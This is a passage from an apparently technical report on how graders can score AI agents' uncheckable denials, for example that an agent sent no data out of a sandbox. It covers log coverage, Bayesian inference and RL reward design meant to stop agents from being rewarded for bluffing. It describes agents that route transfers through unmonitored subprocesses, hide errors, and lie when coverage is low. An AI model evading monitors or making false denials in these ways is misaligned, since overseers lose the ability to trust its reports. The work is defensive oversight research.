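Psychologists have studied the same question by comparing good and bad arguments from ignorance. "Ghosts exist, because nobody has proven that they don't" is plainly bad, but "this drug is safe, because trials found no side effects" may be good. Oaksford and Hahn (2004), in *A Bayesian approach to the argument from ignorance*, conclude that the textbook examples are weak rather than unsound. Hahn and Oaksford (2006), in *A Normative Theory of Argument Strength*, attribute the weakness of the ghost argument to its content rather than its logical form, since we think our tests are poor at detecting ghosts and we already doubted that ghosts existed.

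Hahn and colleagues also show that a source can be more or less complete. An organiser of a staff picnic is asked whether Smith is coming and replies, "Smith hasn't said that he's not coming." If nobody has answered the invitation yet, this is no evidence either way, but if everyone has, it means that Smith is coming. The more colleagues have answered, the stronger the evidence that he is coming.

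They tested whether people reason this way. In one experiment, 73 students and staff at Cardiff University read short dialogues and rated from 0 to 10 how convinced a character should be. Arguments from reliable sources averaged 5.58 and those from unreliable sources 3.21. Positive arguments averaged 4.53, slightly above the 4.27 for negative ones. In a second experiment, 72 students judged what they could infer from a library catalogue, medical notes, a newspaper archive and a train timetable. Negative evidence was always weaker than direct positive evidence, but how much weaker depended on the source. The ratings show that people respond to the factors in the formula, but not that they weigh them correctly.

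Walton and Gordon explain some of the bad cases differently. They say that the American senator Joseph McCarthy reversed the burden of proof in the early 1950s when he accused people of Communist connections because nothing in the files disproved them. Hahn and colleagues reply that this only labels the error, because we can't say that the accuser failed to meet the burden until we know that the absence of evidence is itself weak evidence. The formula supports their reply. Files rarely contain proof that a person is not a Communist, so the lack of such proof was about equally likely for the guilty and the innocent, and should have left the odds about the same. For the same reason, a grader should not suspect an agent merely because no entry supports its denial.

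The burden of proof still matters for deciding how probable a conclusion must be before somebody acts on it, a threshold that probability theory doesn't provide.

### Coverage across several routes

In the sandbox, data could have left through the tool gateway, the shell or a subprocess, and each route has its own coverage. The overall coverage is the average of these, weighted by how likely the agent would have been to use each route if it had sent data out. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

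| Route | Weight | Coverage | Weight × coverage | Share of remaining suspicion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool gateway | 0.5 | 0.99 | 0.495 | 1.5% |
| Shell | 0.3 | 0.6 | 0.18 | 36.9% |
| Subprocess | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 61.5% |

The overall coverage is 0.675. If p was 0.2, finding nothing in the logs lowers it to about 0.075. The last column shows which route the data probably took if the agent did send any, and therefore where better records would help most. A perfect gateway log would lower the 0.075 only to 0.074, whereas a recorder that captured 95% of transfers by subprocesses would lower it to 0.033.

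The weights describe the denied action, not the agent's general activity. Suppose the gateway log has 10,000 entries, the shell log has 200, and nothing recorded the subprocess. A grader who weighted coverage by the number of entries would get 0.98 and put the probability of a transfer at about 0.004, which is 17 times too low. Most of those 10,000 entries are routine web requests, and another 10,000 would make the log look more thorough without making an unrecorded upload any easier to detect.

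A developer can estimate the weights by giving similar agents tasks in which they are allowed to send data out and recording which routes they choose. The recording must cover every route, because agents will appear to seldom use any route that isn't recorded.

### Sensors that fail together and agents that avoid them

Adding a second recorder on the same route improves coverage, but often by less than it seems, because both can miss the same transfers. If each misses 10% of transfers and the misses are independent, both miss only 1%, so the combined coverage is 0.99. If instead 8% of transfers use encryption that neither recorder can read, each may still miss 10%, but most of those misses overlap. Together they miss just over 8%, for a combined coverage of 0.92. With p at 0.2, if neither log shows a transfer, the probability that the agent acted is then about 0.020, compared with 0.0025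 when the misses are independent.

Recorders can share other weaknesses, such as running on the same machine or relying on the same clock. If the grader doesn't know how much their failures overlap, the safe choice is to use the better recorder's coverage alone, since adding a second recorder can't reduce coverage.

An agent that chooses its route to avoid the logs is a worse problem. The average coverage of 0.675 applies to an agent that picks routes for convenience. An agent that meant to hide a transfer, and knew that nothing recorded subprocesses, would use a subprocess every time. Coverage for that agent would be 0, and a silent log would leave p unchanged. Stephens gives the example of a cabin in the snow. A lack of bear tracks normally suggests that no bear has visited, but if a friend who likes to cover up bear tracks is staying at the cabin, the snow will be smooth whether or not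 a bear came.

A grader usually can't tell which sort of agent it is dealing with. Let q be the probability that an agent which sent data out would have deliberately chosen the unrecorded route. The overall coverage is (1 − q) × 0.675. If q is 0.5, coverage drops to about 0.34, and a silent log lowers p only from 0.2 to 0.142. Since q is hard to estimate, a grader should report the coverage of the weakest route, which is zero in the sandbox, alongside the average. A cautious reader will want the weakest route's coverage first.

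### Measuring coverage

The most direct method is to perform the denied action deliberately and check whether the logs record it. For the sandbox, a developer could send a harmless marked file to an address they control, varying whether it goes through the gateway, from a script, or from a helper program that the test suite launches. If the grader doesn't know which runs contain these seeded actions, the test also measures how well the grader reads the logs.

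A record that misses nothing in a test may still miss actions elsewhere. If the true miss rate is m, the probability of n independent tests without a miss is (1 − m)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when m is about 3/n. By the rule of three, n tests without a miss therefore give 95% confidence that the miss rate is no higher than about 3/n. Thirty such tests support a coverage of at least 0.9, and 300 support at least 0.99. If the record misses one seeded action in 300, the upper limit on the miss rate rises from 1% to about 1.6%.

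The rule applies separately to each route, so 300 uploads through the gateway provide no evidence about subprocesses. The tests must also vary as real transfers would. Sending the same file to the same address 300 times in one afternoon is closer to a single test.

When seeding is impractical, a developer can compare two logs of the same kind of event using capture-recapture, a method from ecology. Ecologists estimate the number of fish in a lake by marking one catch, releasing it, and counting how many fish in a second catch carry the mark. Suppose that over many runs, the harness log lists 80 transfers, a network monitor lists 60, and 48 appear in both.

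- The harness log contains 48 of the monitor's 60 transfers, so its coverage is about 0.8.
- The monitor's log contains 48 of the harness's 80, so its coverage is about 0.6.
- The estimated total is 80 × 60 / 48 = 100 transfers. The two logs together list 92 different ones, so about 8 are missing from both.

The estimate assumes that the two logs miss transfers independently. If 50 more transfers took a route that neither log covers, none of the three counts would change, and the harness log's true coverage would be 80 out of 150, or 0.53. Capture-recapture is useful for finding logging lapses on routes the logs cover, but it cannot reveal a route that neither log covers.

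The result also depends on whether an event means an attempted call or a completed one. In Dai and colleagues' GPT-5.5 runs, SWE-agent's saved records covered 91% of attempted calls but close to 100% of completed ones, because SWE-agent had refused almost all the calls that were missing. Grading a denial about attempts therefore requires the coverage figure for attempted calls.

Veterinary authorities face this problem when they have to show that a country is free of an animal disease. They cannot test every animal, so Martin, Cameron and Greiner published a method in 2007 for calculating how likely a surveillance system would be to detect the disease if it were present. An analyst draws a tree of the steps between infection and detection. An infected animal might have to belong to a herd that inspectors visit, show symptoms that the farmer notices, and test positive in a laboratory. The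 analyst estimates the probability of each step, multiplies the probabilities along each branch, and gives more weight to the kinds of herd where infection is more likely.

The result, called the sensitivity of the system, corresponds to c. If surveillance finds nothing, the probability that the country is free of the disease is (1 − p)/(1 − pc). This is the silent-log formula, written for the probability of innocence. That probability is then used to set the prior for the next period, after an adjustment for the chance that the disease has arrived since.

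A developer can draw the same kind of tree for an agent's action. For a subprocess that uploads a file, the steps might be that the network recorder is running, that it captures the connection, that the capture reaches the grader, and that the grader recognises the file. If the probabilities are 0.99, 0.95, 0.98 and 0.9, the coverage is their product, about 0.83, and the weakest step is the grader recognising the file.

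Veterinary analysts also have to state a design prevalence, the smallest level of infection that the system should be able to find. Grading a denial requires a similar threshold. A recorder that would almost certainly catch the upload of a whole customer database might well miss one customer's name hidden in a web address, so a coverage figure for "I sent no data" means little without the size of the smallest transfer it covers. The analogy is limited because an agent, unlike an infection, might choose to act where monitoring is weakest.

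None of these methods covers a route that nobody has thought of. A grader can allow for this by reserving some weight for unlisted routes and giving them a coverage of zero. If the reserve is 0.05, overall coverage can't exceed 0.95 however good the logs are, so a silent log can't lower a p of 0.2 below about 0.012. The grader still has to choose the size of the reserve by judgement, so Strevens's objection still applies to it.

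### A confidence score that shows its parts

Suppose two denials each have a probability of 0.976 of being true. In one case, the grader began with a p of 0.2 and read a log with a coverage of 0.9. In the other, the grader trusted the agent from the start, with a p of 0.024, and had no log at all. A single number hides the fact that the second denial rests entirely on trust. A useful confidence score therefore lists its components separately. For the sandbox, it might look like this:

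| Component | Entry |
|---|---|
| Verdict | Unverifiable |
| Scope | Any transfer of the customer file out of the sandbox, by any listed route, during the whole run |
| Coverage | 0.675 on average; 0 on the weakest route (subprocesses) |
| Uncertainty of the coverage | Between 0.55 and 0.75, from seeded tests and estimated route weights |
| Prior | 0.2, from earlier runs of similar agents |
| Probability that the denial is true | 0.925, or between 0.90 and 0.94 given the range of coverage |

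A reader who disagrees with the prior can replace it. For example, an auditor who sets the probability that the agent sent the file at p = 0.6 would conclude from the same logs that the denial is true with probability 0.67. Readers with different priors can still accept the same factor of 1 − c, here 0.325, if they agree on the route weights.

For one run, the probability depends only on the average of the plausible miss rates, not on their spread. After 300 clean tests, and assuming that every miss rate seemed equally plausible beforehand, that average is 1/302, or about 0.3%. This figure suits a best estimate, but a guarantee calls for the rule-of-three limit of 1%. The spread shows how much the score could change with further testing. It matters more when a developer applies one coverage estimate to thousands of runs, because an error in that estimate would affect every run in the same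 direction.

To check the scores, a developer needs runs in which the truth is known from a better source. Roughly nine in ten denials that scored about 0.9 should be true. A score can pass this check and still be a bad reward in training, because an agent can adapt to whatever raises the reward.

### Whether high coverage can count as confirmation

If coverage reaches 0.99 or 0.999, should the verdict be "confirmed" or still "unverifiable" with a high score?

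The case for allowing "confirmed" is partly practical. Every claim that a record is complete depends on facts that nobody knows with certainty, such as that a recorder was running and that no cable bypassed it. A grader who required certainty could therefore never confirm anything. Courts decide cases without it. Walton and Gordon point out that civil courts decide on the preponderance of the evidence and criminal courts require proof beyond reasonable doubt, and their model of argument fixes the standard at the opening stage. A grader could likewise set a threshold before opening the log. Readers who have to act on thousands of reports may also find "unverifiable" an unhelpful label for a denial that is almost certainly true.

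By definition, a denial is confirmed only if it is true in every run that fits the records, and at a coverage of 0.99, some runs in which the agent did what it denies still fit. This strict definition has a practical advantage over a probability threshold, because when each denial in a set is confirmed, the whole set is confirmed too. Suppose a report contains 50 denials, each with an independent probability of 0.99 of being true. A grader with a threshold of 0.99 would confirm each of them, although the probability that all 50 are true is only about 0.61.

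A threshold on the final probability would also let the grader confirm a denial from the prior alone. An agent with a p of 0.005 would clear a threshold of 0.99 without any log, so "confirmed" would mean only that the grader already trusted it. Setting the threshold on coverage avoids this but leaves a third problem. Among 10,000 denials with a p of 0.2 and a coverage of 0.99, about 2,000 are false, and the logs miss 20 of those. The grader would confirm 8,020 denials with an error rate of only 0.25%, but the 20 errors are all cases in which the agent acted in a way the logs miss. Anyone who uses the verdicts to decide which behaviour is safe would therefore approve exactly the behaviour that needs attention.

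It is better to reserve "confirmed" for cases where the grader can explain why no listed route could have carried an unrecorded action, and to state the assumptions behind that explanation. The explanation could be that all traffic must pass through a network device, but a test in which the log happened to miss nothing is not enough. The doubt that the other side points to remains, but it now lies in stated assumptions that somebody can check. Seeded tests can disprove these assumptions, just as a log entry can disprove a denial. If the log misses even one seeded action, the record was not complete and the grader must withdraw the confirmation.

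People who act on a denial can still set their own threshold for trusting it. A developer cleaning up a test environment might accept an unverifiable denial with a score of 0.95, while a hospital could require confirmation before trusting the same denial about patient records.

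## What an unverifiable denial should earn in training

People who act on a denial can each decide how much doubt to accept, but a training run needs a definite rule for scoring every report, including those with denials nobody can check. If the reward for such a denial is too high, an agent that did what it denies gains by lying, and if it is too low, an agent that didn't do it loses by telling the truth.

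Both errors are easy to calculate from a small table of payoffs. The table and the results derived from it are this report's own unless a source is named. They compare expected rewards, and an expected reward is the sum of each possible reward multiplied by its probability.

| Report | Grader's finding | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Denial | Confirmed | +1 |
| Denial | Refuted | −L |
| Denial | Unverifiable | u |
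| Admission | True | a |
| "I cannot tell" | Any | 0 |

L is a positive number that the developer chooses. Coverage is again c, and the confirmation rate k is the probability that the grader confirms a true denial. The grader is sound, so it never refutes a true denial or confirms a false one.

### When the agent knows that it acted

Suppose the agent in the sandbox uploaded the customer file and knows it. If it denies this, the grader refutes the denial with probability c and otherwise finds it unverifiable. The denial is therefore worth (1 − c)u − cL on average, and an admission is worth a. Denying pays if

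(1 − c)u − cL > a, or equivalently c < (u − a)/(u + L),

as long as u + L is positive.

| u | L | a | Denying pays if coverage is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 9 | 0 | 0.1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0.33 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | Never |

In the rows with u = 1, the grader gives full marks to any denial it can't refute. With L = 1 and no reward for admissions, an agent that took the action gains by denying it whenever coverage is below one half. A reward of 0.5 for a true admission lowers that threshold to one quarter.

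A developer could raise the penalty instead, but the penalty needed grows quickly as coverage falls. With u = 1 and a = 0, L must be at least 9 at a coverage of 0.1 and at least 99 at a coverage of 0.01. At zero coverage no penalty is large enough, because the agent never incurs it.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) prove a more general condition of the same form in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*. In their model, one AI system monitors another by reading everything it did, and a verifier turns justified accusations into penalties. If the verifier is perfect, honesty earns more than deception when, for every deceptive strategy, the expected penalty exceeds what the agent gains from the evaluator's incomplete view. They conclude that a large enough weight on the penalty is sufficient. That works when the monitor can detect the deception, but here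 nothing recorded the subprocess's traffic, so a monitor would have no record of it to read.

*Truth and Deception* (2026) models this extreme case with a sender who reports to a receiver. If the true state is never revealed and penalties depend only on the reports, the penalties have no effect, because the sender can mislead the receiver without changing anything the enforcer sees. Only the sender's own cost of lying then restrains it.

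The reliable way to stop paying for bluffs is therefore to set u no higher than a. Denying then gains nothing at any coverage.

These thresholds use the actual coverage, which determines the rewards an agent receives in training. An agent that plans ahead would use its own estimate of coverage instead. In *Epistemic Traps*, Xu, Qu and colleagues (2026) model agents that misunderstand their environment. They conclude that deception depends on the risk the agent believes it faces, and can persist whatever the real risk is. If an agent wrongly believes that nobody reads the gateway log, high coverage won't deter its first bluff.

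### When the agent did nothing

An agent that knows it sent nothing earns k + (1 − k)u on average by denying, and 0 by saying "I cannot tell."

If a strict developer sets u = −1, a denial without proof scores the same as a false one. A true denial is then worth 2k − 1, which is negative when the grader can confirm fewer than half of true denials. In that case, the agent does better to claim ignorance of something it knows. In the sandbox, no log covers the subprocess, so k is 0 and the agent would lose a full point for each true denial.

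A milder penalty reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. For any negative u, an innocent agent scores higher by claiming ignorance than by denying if the confirmation rate k is below −u/(1 − u), which is one third for u = −0.5. To protect the innocent agent at every confirmation rate, u must be zero or more.

If a is 0, only u = 0 meets both requirements. If a is 0.5, any u from 0 to 0.5 does. But rewarding admissions without checking them can encourage false confessions. With a = 0.5 and u = 0, an innocent agent earns 0.5 by confessing, which is more than its true denial earns whenever k is below 0.5. Admissions are often easier to check than denials, because the agent can say what it sent, where and when, and the grader can look for the file at its destination. A developer should give the reward a only after such a check, and give an unchecked admission 0, the same as "I cannot tell".

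*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) has a similar rule for false claims of success. The system records a "confirmed lie" only if running the grader again proves that the task failed. If the grader can't be run again, the system leaves the accusation unconfirmed. It labels a false report a lie without checking whether the agent knew it was false, so an agent that can't know what its subprocesses did could be recorded as lying when it made an honest mistake.

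### When the agent does not know

An agent that launched a test suite may have no idea whether a helper program sent the customer file. Let q be the probability it gives to the file having left. With u = 0, denying is worth

(1 − q)k − qcL,

because the denial earns 1 if it is true and the grader confirms it, and −L if it is false and the grader refutes it. If c is above zero, denying beats saying "I cannot tell" when

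q/(1 − q) < k/(Lc).

With a complete record, k and c are both 1 and the condition becomes q/(1 − q) < 1/L. The agent should then deny only if it is more than L/(1 + L) sure that nothing left. This is Chow's rule, a 1970 result on when a classifier should decline to answer. *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models that earn 1 for a correct answer, lose a fixed amount for a wrong one and get 0 for abstaining. A developer who wants agents to be 90% sure before they deny would set L to 9.

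An incomplete record changes the effective penalty from L to Lc/k. If L is 1, c is 0.9 and k is 0.3, the effective penalty is 3, and the agent must be 75% sure, instead of 50%, for a denial to be worthwhile. If the agent's conduct doesn't affect whether the record is complete, k can't exceed c, because a record good enough to confirm a true denial would have caught a false one. In that case, gaps in the record never lower the confidence the agent needs.

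The amount at stake also shrinks as the logs cover less. Suppose k equals c, L is 1, and the agent thinks there is a 10% chance that the file left. The expected reward for a denial is then 0.8c, which is 0.72 at a coverage of 0.9, 0.04 at a coverage of 0.05, and 0 when no log covers any route. In that last case, a denial earns the same as "I cannot tell", whether q is 0.01 or 0.6.

Setting u = 0 "neither rewards nor punishes guessing" only in the sense that, when the record can't settle the question, the agent's expected reward is the same whether it guesses or admits ignorance. The reward doesn't teach the agent to be honest in such runs, so its reports will depend on habits it learned elsewhere. A positive u would be worse. If u and a were both 0.5, an agent that knew it had acted would gain nothing by bluffing, but an agent with no idea whether it had acted would earn 0.5 for denying and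 0 for admitting ignorance, so it would learn to deny every time.

In the sandbox, average coverage was 0.675, but the grader can never confirm the full denial, so k is 0 and denying is worth −0.675qL. An agent certain of its innocence loses nothing by denying, but if it has any doubt, "I cannot tell" scores higher. With L = 1, an agent that is 99% sure of its innocence loses only about 0.007 by denying.

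A narrower denial avoids this problem. "No request through the tool gateway contained the customer file" can earn +1, because the gateway's record is complete. The developer has to decide beforehand which narrower denials count, or agents will collect the reward for trivial ones.

An agent could also state a probability instead of choosing between a denial and "I cannot tell". Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, recommend that models always answer and state their confidence, and that training score this confidence with a strictly proper rule, under which a model gets its best expected score by reporting its true confidence. Their example is the Brier score, 1 − (Y − r)², where r is the reported probability and Y is 1 if the event happened and 0 otherwise.

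An unverifiable denial has no known Y, so a developer might score only the runs that the records settle. That would distort the reports. The agent's best report would be the probability that it acted given that the records settle the question, which is

qc / (qc + (1 − q)k).

With c = 0.9 and k = 0.3, an agent that believes q is 0.1 should report 0.25. If k is 0, only guilty runs produce a verdict, so the agent should report that it certainly acted. If both rates are above zero and the developer knows them, the developer can correct the distortion by weighting each confirmed run by 1/k and each refuted run by 1/c. Weighting can't correct it when k is 0, because there are no confirmed runs to weight.

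### Paying what the grader believes

Scoring a denial by the probability that it is true can reward bluffing, even if the grader's probabilities are perfectly calibrated. Under this scheme, the agent gets nearly full marks for a denial that is almost certainly true and loses marks for a doubtful one.

Suppose 2% of the agents that deny sending data did send some, coverage is 0.2, L is 1, and the grader can never confirm a denial.

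1. By the silent-log formula, a denial that the log doesn't contradict is false with probability 0.02 × 0.8 / (0.02 × 0.8 + 0.98), or about 0.016.
2. The grader pays the expected value of the denial, so u is 0.984 × 1 − 0.016 × 1, or about 0.97.
3. An agent that sent data and denies it has a 0.8 chance of earning 0.97 and a 0.2 chance of losing 1. Its average reward is about +0.57.

A guilty agent earns more by denying misconduct than by admitting it, whether an admission earns 0 or 0.5. About 98% of these denials are true, but the grader can't distinguish guilty agents from innocent ones, so it has to give both the same reward. The rarer misconduct is, the more a guilty agent gains from a false denial, because more of the other agents' denials are true.

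Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) study this problem in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. They consider reinforcement learning from human feedback, where people's choices between runs determine the reward. In one example, an agent has to install a graphics driver and then CUDA, a package for computing on graphics chips. It can add a command that hides any error message. When the log doesn't mention CUDA, the evaluator assigns some probability to the installation having failed and the agent having hidden the error, and the rest to the agent never having tried. If the evaluator considers hiding unlikely enough, the agent learns to hide errors. In a small simulation, the agent's behaviour changed exactly where their formula predicted.

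They also prove a general result for evaluators who see only part of what happened. Suppose the strategy the evaluator rates highest isn't optimal, and the evaluator rates an optimal strategy lower. Compared with that optimal strategy, the top-rated one must make the evaluator overestimate its results more ("deceptive inflation"), sacrifice real value to avoid being underestimated ("overjustification"), or both.

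A grader that updates its beliefs as agents learn to bluff may still reward bluffing. Lang and colleagues note that the gap between apparent and true performance disappears if the evaluator reasons perfectly and knows exactly how the agent behaves, though they call this case unrealistic. Even then, the agent can have an incentive to bluff in a single run. In the example above, suppose the agent acts in 2% of all runs and a = 0. If it always admits acting, the grader can trust every denial, and the average reward over all runs is 0.98. If it always denies acting, the average falls to 0.96, as it should. But one run hardly changes the grader's beliefs, so in each run where it acted, the agent still earns about 0.57 more by denying it. Training that scores runs one at a time will reinforce those denials.

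With the same coverage and penalty, a fully informed grader would still reward guilty denials on average until the agent committed misconduct in about 43% of runs. At that rate, the probability that an uncontradicted denial is false has risen to 0.375, u has fallen to 0.25, and a guilty denial earns 0.8 × 0.25 − 0.2 × 1 = 0.

The grader may not even learn that its estimate of 2% is out of date. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (Moya, Thornley and Lin, 2026) shows that what a developer can observe during training is generally not enough to detect the wrong answers that a grader accepts. Its solution requires auditing some of the answers. A calibrated belief still helps a person decide whether to rely on a report, because that person's trust isn't the agent's reward.

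### Why zero is not neutral within a group

In the payoff table, a reward of 0 is neutral, but GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose an agent attempts the same task eight times. The grader confirms four denials, refutes two, and can't verify the other two because a recorder failed. With L = 1 and u = 0, the average reward is (4 − 2)/8 = 0.25. Each unverifiable denial earns 0, which is 0.25 below average, so training makes it less likely. If the grader had confirmed two and refuted four, the average would have been −0.25, and training would have made the same two unverifiable denials more likely.

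Wei, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *TruthRL*, observed both effects with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0 for "I don't know" and −1 for a wrong answer. During training, abstentions became more common in groups where all the other answers were wrong, and less common in groups with at least one correct answer. Strictly, these rewards favour abstention only when wrong answers outnumber correct ones, because the group's average reward is then below the 0 earned by abstaining. A group with one correct and five wrong answers would still favour abstention.

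This doesn't necessarily mean that training favours "I cannot tell" over an unverifiable denial. Both earn 0, so in the same group both are equally far below average. Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, calculate the expected effect of a group when the algorithm subtracts the average but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. For two possible verdicts on the same task, the push towards the first is proportional to

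(n − 1)h(1 − h)(μ₁ − μ₂),

where n is the number of answers, h is the probability of giving the first verdict, and μ₁ and μ₂ are the verdicts' expected rewards. The group average has dropped out. Over many groups, the choice between two reports therefore depends on their expected rewards, as the payoff table assumes.

A zero reward still adds noise to training, because a few recorder failures can make true denials less likely for several updates. It also applies to everything the agent did in that run, including whatever made the run hard to check.

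Bottman and Oblomkov point out that an update that encourages a true statement can also encourage the same statement as a bluff in other runs. In one of their experiments, a model can either call a program correct without proof or call it buggy and supply an input that makes the program fail. Rewarding "correct" on sound programs also makes the model more likely to say it about faulty ones. Similarly, rewarding "I sent no data" when it is true can make an agent more likely to say it when it is false. A reward only slightly on the right side of the threshold may therefore fail at first, while the agent is still learning to deny in innocent runs. The effect fades once the agent denies in nearly all of them.

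### What dividing by the standard deviation does to the penalty

Standard GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. He et al. show that if a group contains only two different rewards, this step removes any effect of the distance between them. *EchoSpec* (2026), a study of search agents, proves this for groups made up only of abstentions and wrong answers.

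The same result holds for denials. Suppose six of eight denials are unverifiable and earn 0, and the other two are refuted and earn −L. The unverifiable ones get an advantage of √(2/6), or about +0.58, and the refuted ones get −√(6/2), or about −1.73. These numbers are the same whether L is 1 or 99, so raising the penalty to deter bluffing at low coverage would change nothing in such groups. Training would make the unverifiable denials more likely, including any that are bluffs, only because the grader refuted the other two.

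Che and colleagues find a related effect when almost every run in a group abstains. If seven runs say "I cannot tell" and one denies, the denial's advantage is about +2.65 (√7) if the grader confirms it and −2.65 if it is refuted. The size of the penalty again has no effect, so training proceeds as if L were 1. In their example, a penalty of 4.5 should make a model answer only when it is at least 82% sure, but the division lowers that threshold to 50%.

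He and colleagues solve this by subtracting the average and leaving out the division. They warn that very large penalties can then dominate the updates and make training unstable, so when the penalty is large they scale all three rewards down together, which leaves the threshold for answering unchanged.

Changing u also affects the other reports. Pan, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *TIAR* that a higher reward for abstaining raises the group average, so correct answers are reinforced less. In the group of eight, raising u from 0 to 1 would raise the average from 0.25 to 0.5 and cut the advantage of each confirmed denial from 0.75 to 0.5. They avoid this by computing the advantages first and then adjusting only those of the abstentions. A developer could use the same method to set the advantage of an unverifiable denial to zero.

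### Zero, the group mean or exclusion

There are two obvious ways to stop a single unverifiable denial from making the agent more or less likely to deny. The grader can give it the average of the other rewards, or the developer can leave it out of both the average and the update. The table shows the advantages in the group of eight, without division by the standard deviation.

| Treatment of the two unverifiable denials | Average | Confirmed | Refuted | Unverifiable |
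|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward of zero | 0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 | −0.25 |
| Reward equal to the mean of the other six | 0.33 | +0.67 | −1.33 | 0 |
| Left out of the update but not the average | 0.25 | +0.75 | −1.25 | None |
| Left out of both | 0.33 | +0.67 | −1.33 | None |

Leaving unverifiable denials out of the update but not the average is a mistake, because their zeros still lower the average. Every confirmed denial then looks better than it should, and every refuted one looks less bad. Giving unverifiable denials the mean reward produces the same advantages here as leaving them out of both the average and the update. If the algorithm divides by the standard deviation, the two methods produce advantages of different sizes, because the two average rewards reduce the group's standard deviation.

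Both methods can teach the agent to bluff, because they give an unverifiable denial an advantage of zero, which is higher than that of any report scoring below the group average. In this group, a true admission with a = 0 would have an advantage of about −0.33. A false denial would have −1.33 if the grader refuted it and 0 otherwise, for an average of −1.33c at coverage c. At a coverage of 0.1 that is −0.13, so the agent would learn to bluff. With u set to the mean of 0.33 in the payoff table, the threshold formula gives the same result, with bluffing scoring higher than admitting when coverage is below 0.25.

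An agent that doesn't know what its subprocess did has the same incentive, because "I cannot tell" also scores 0.33 below the average. If refuted denials outnumber confirmed ones, the average is negative and the error reverses, so a true denial may do worse than a claim of ignorance. Grading that is neutral for one denial in one update therefore still biases the agent's choice between reports.

The developer can fix this by basing the exclusion on the records, not on what the agent said. If the records don't settle what happened, the developer leaves the run out, whether the agent denied the action, admitted it or said it couldn't tell. An agent that acted then gains nothing by denying it at any coverage. If its action left a trace, denying earns −L and admitting earns a. If it left none, the agent's report doesn't affect training. A true denial still earns more than "I cannot tell" whenever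 the grader can confirm it, and an agent that doesn't know faces the same condition on q as when u = 0.

An admission may lead the grader to evidence that it would not otherwise have found. The run would then count as settled, and the admission could earn less than the average reward, whereas a denial would have been left out of training. The developer should therefore give such an admission at least the average reward. Leaving out a whole run would also discard what the agent could learn from it about the task, so the developer should score the denial separately and exclude only that score.

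If the records settle none of the runs in a group, the denials provide no training signal under any of the three treatments. *JURY-RL* (Chen, Fu and colleagues, 2026) considers this a serious drawback in mathematics. Its system takes the most common answer in a group and tries to prove it with the proof checker Lean. If the proof attempt is inconclusive, the system penalises the common answer and distributes rewards among the others so that the total is zero. Rewarding the common answer might reinforce an error, and giving every answer zero would stall learning.

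That is reasonable when the less common answers include other candidates for the truth, but harmful for denials. Suppose six of eight runs truthfully deny sending data, two say "I cannot tell", and nobody can check. With the penalty strength set to 1, the formula from *JURY-RL* gives each denial about −0.19 and each "I cannot tell" about +0.56. The agent would learn to stop making a true statement because most of its runs made it, so it is better to give these runs no training signal than an invented one.

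The limited evidence on excluding answers from training comes from a different problem, in which answers run past a length limit and the grader never sees how they would have ended. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of research on faulty graders, penalising these answers adds noise to the reward. Excluding them helped when the length limit was short but not when it was long. Exclusion may therefore be fair to each answer without improving the trained model, so a developer would have to test it directly on denials.

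## Experiments that pay for answers nobody checks

The payoff table is based on the assumption that an agent learns to give whichever report earns more reward on average. Several experiments test this assumption on small models, but none uses an agent's denials. Bottman and Oblomkov come closest, because they trained models by deliberately rewarding one kind of claim without checking it.

In the code experiment mentioned earlier, the answer "buggy" earns r if it comes with an input on which the program fails, and 0 otherwise. The answer "correct" earns b whether or not it is true.

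Calling a program correct amounts to denying that it has any faults. One failing input refutes this denial, but passing tests can't confirm it, because the program may still fail on an untested input. The reward b corresponds to u, the reward for an unverifiable denial, and coverage is zero because the grader never catches a bluff.

Half of the programs were correct solutions to short Python exercises. Each of the others contained one small change, such as a wrong constant, that made it fail a hidden test. The reward did not depend on the hidden tests, so each faulty program represented a program with a fault that tests miss. Bottman and Oblomkov knew which programs were faulty, so they could measure how often the models bluffed.

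### Where bluffing starts to pay

Suppose the model gives two answers about the same faulty program. In one, it bluffs by answering "correct", which earns b. In the other, it answers "buggy" and gives a counterexample that works with probability p.

1. The honest answer earns pr on average.
2. The expected average of the two rewards is (b + pr)/2.
3. The bluff's expected advantage is b − (b + pr)/2, which equals (b − pr)/2. The honest answer's is (pr − b)/2.

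Training therefore favours the bluff if b is larger than pr, and the honest answer if pr is larger. A larger group changes the size of these advantages but not their signs. One of the models, a 3-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Coder, wrote working counterexamples in 73.5% of its attempts before this training. With b at 0.3, training favoured the honest answer only if r was above about 0.41.

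The same reasoning lowers the limit on u, the reward for an unverifiable denial. If an admission earns a only when the grader verifies it, which happens with probability p, the expected reward for admitting is pa. To avoid rewarding bluffs at any level of coverage, a developer has to keep u at or below pa, not just a. With a = 0.5 and p = 0.7, the limit is 0.35.

Bottman and Oblomkov ran most of their experiments on logic puzzles, which they could generate in any number and check exactly. In each puzzle, the model is given some facts and rules and must decide whether a statement follows from them. The answer "it follows" earns b without a valid proof, so it corresponds to "correct". The answer "it does not follow" earns r if the model correctly lists everything that does follow.

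The experiments tested the threshold in seven conditions. Four used puzzles of two difficulties, with and without an earlier round of training that rewarded only valid proofs and so raised p. Two used code, and one used school mathematics with the option of answering "I don't know". For code and puzzles, honesty is how often the model gives the honest verdict when the program is faulty or the puzzle's statement doesn't follow. For mathematics, it is the share of problems the model answers. A run collapsed if honesty ended at 20% or less and survived if it ended at 60% or more. Among the ratios pr/b at which all runs had the same outcome, the table gives those closest to the threshold.

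| Condition | p before training | All runs collapsed at | All runs survived at |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easier puzzles | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.95 |
| Easier puzzles, after proof training | 0.86 | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Harder puzzles | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.07 |
| Harder puzzles, after proof training | 0.77 | None | 1.07 |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 0.735 | 0.95 | 2.00 |
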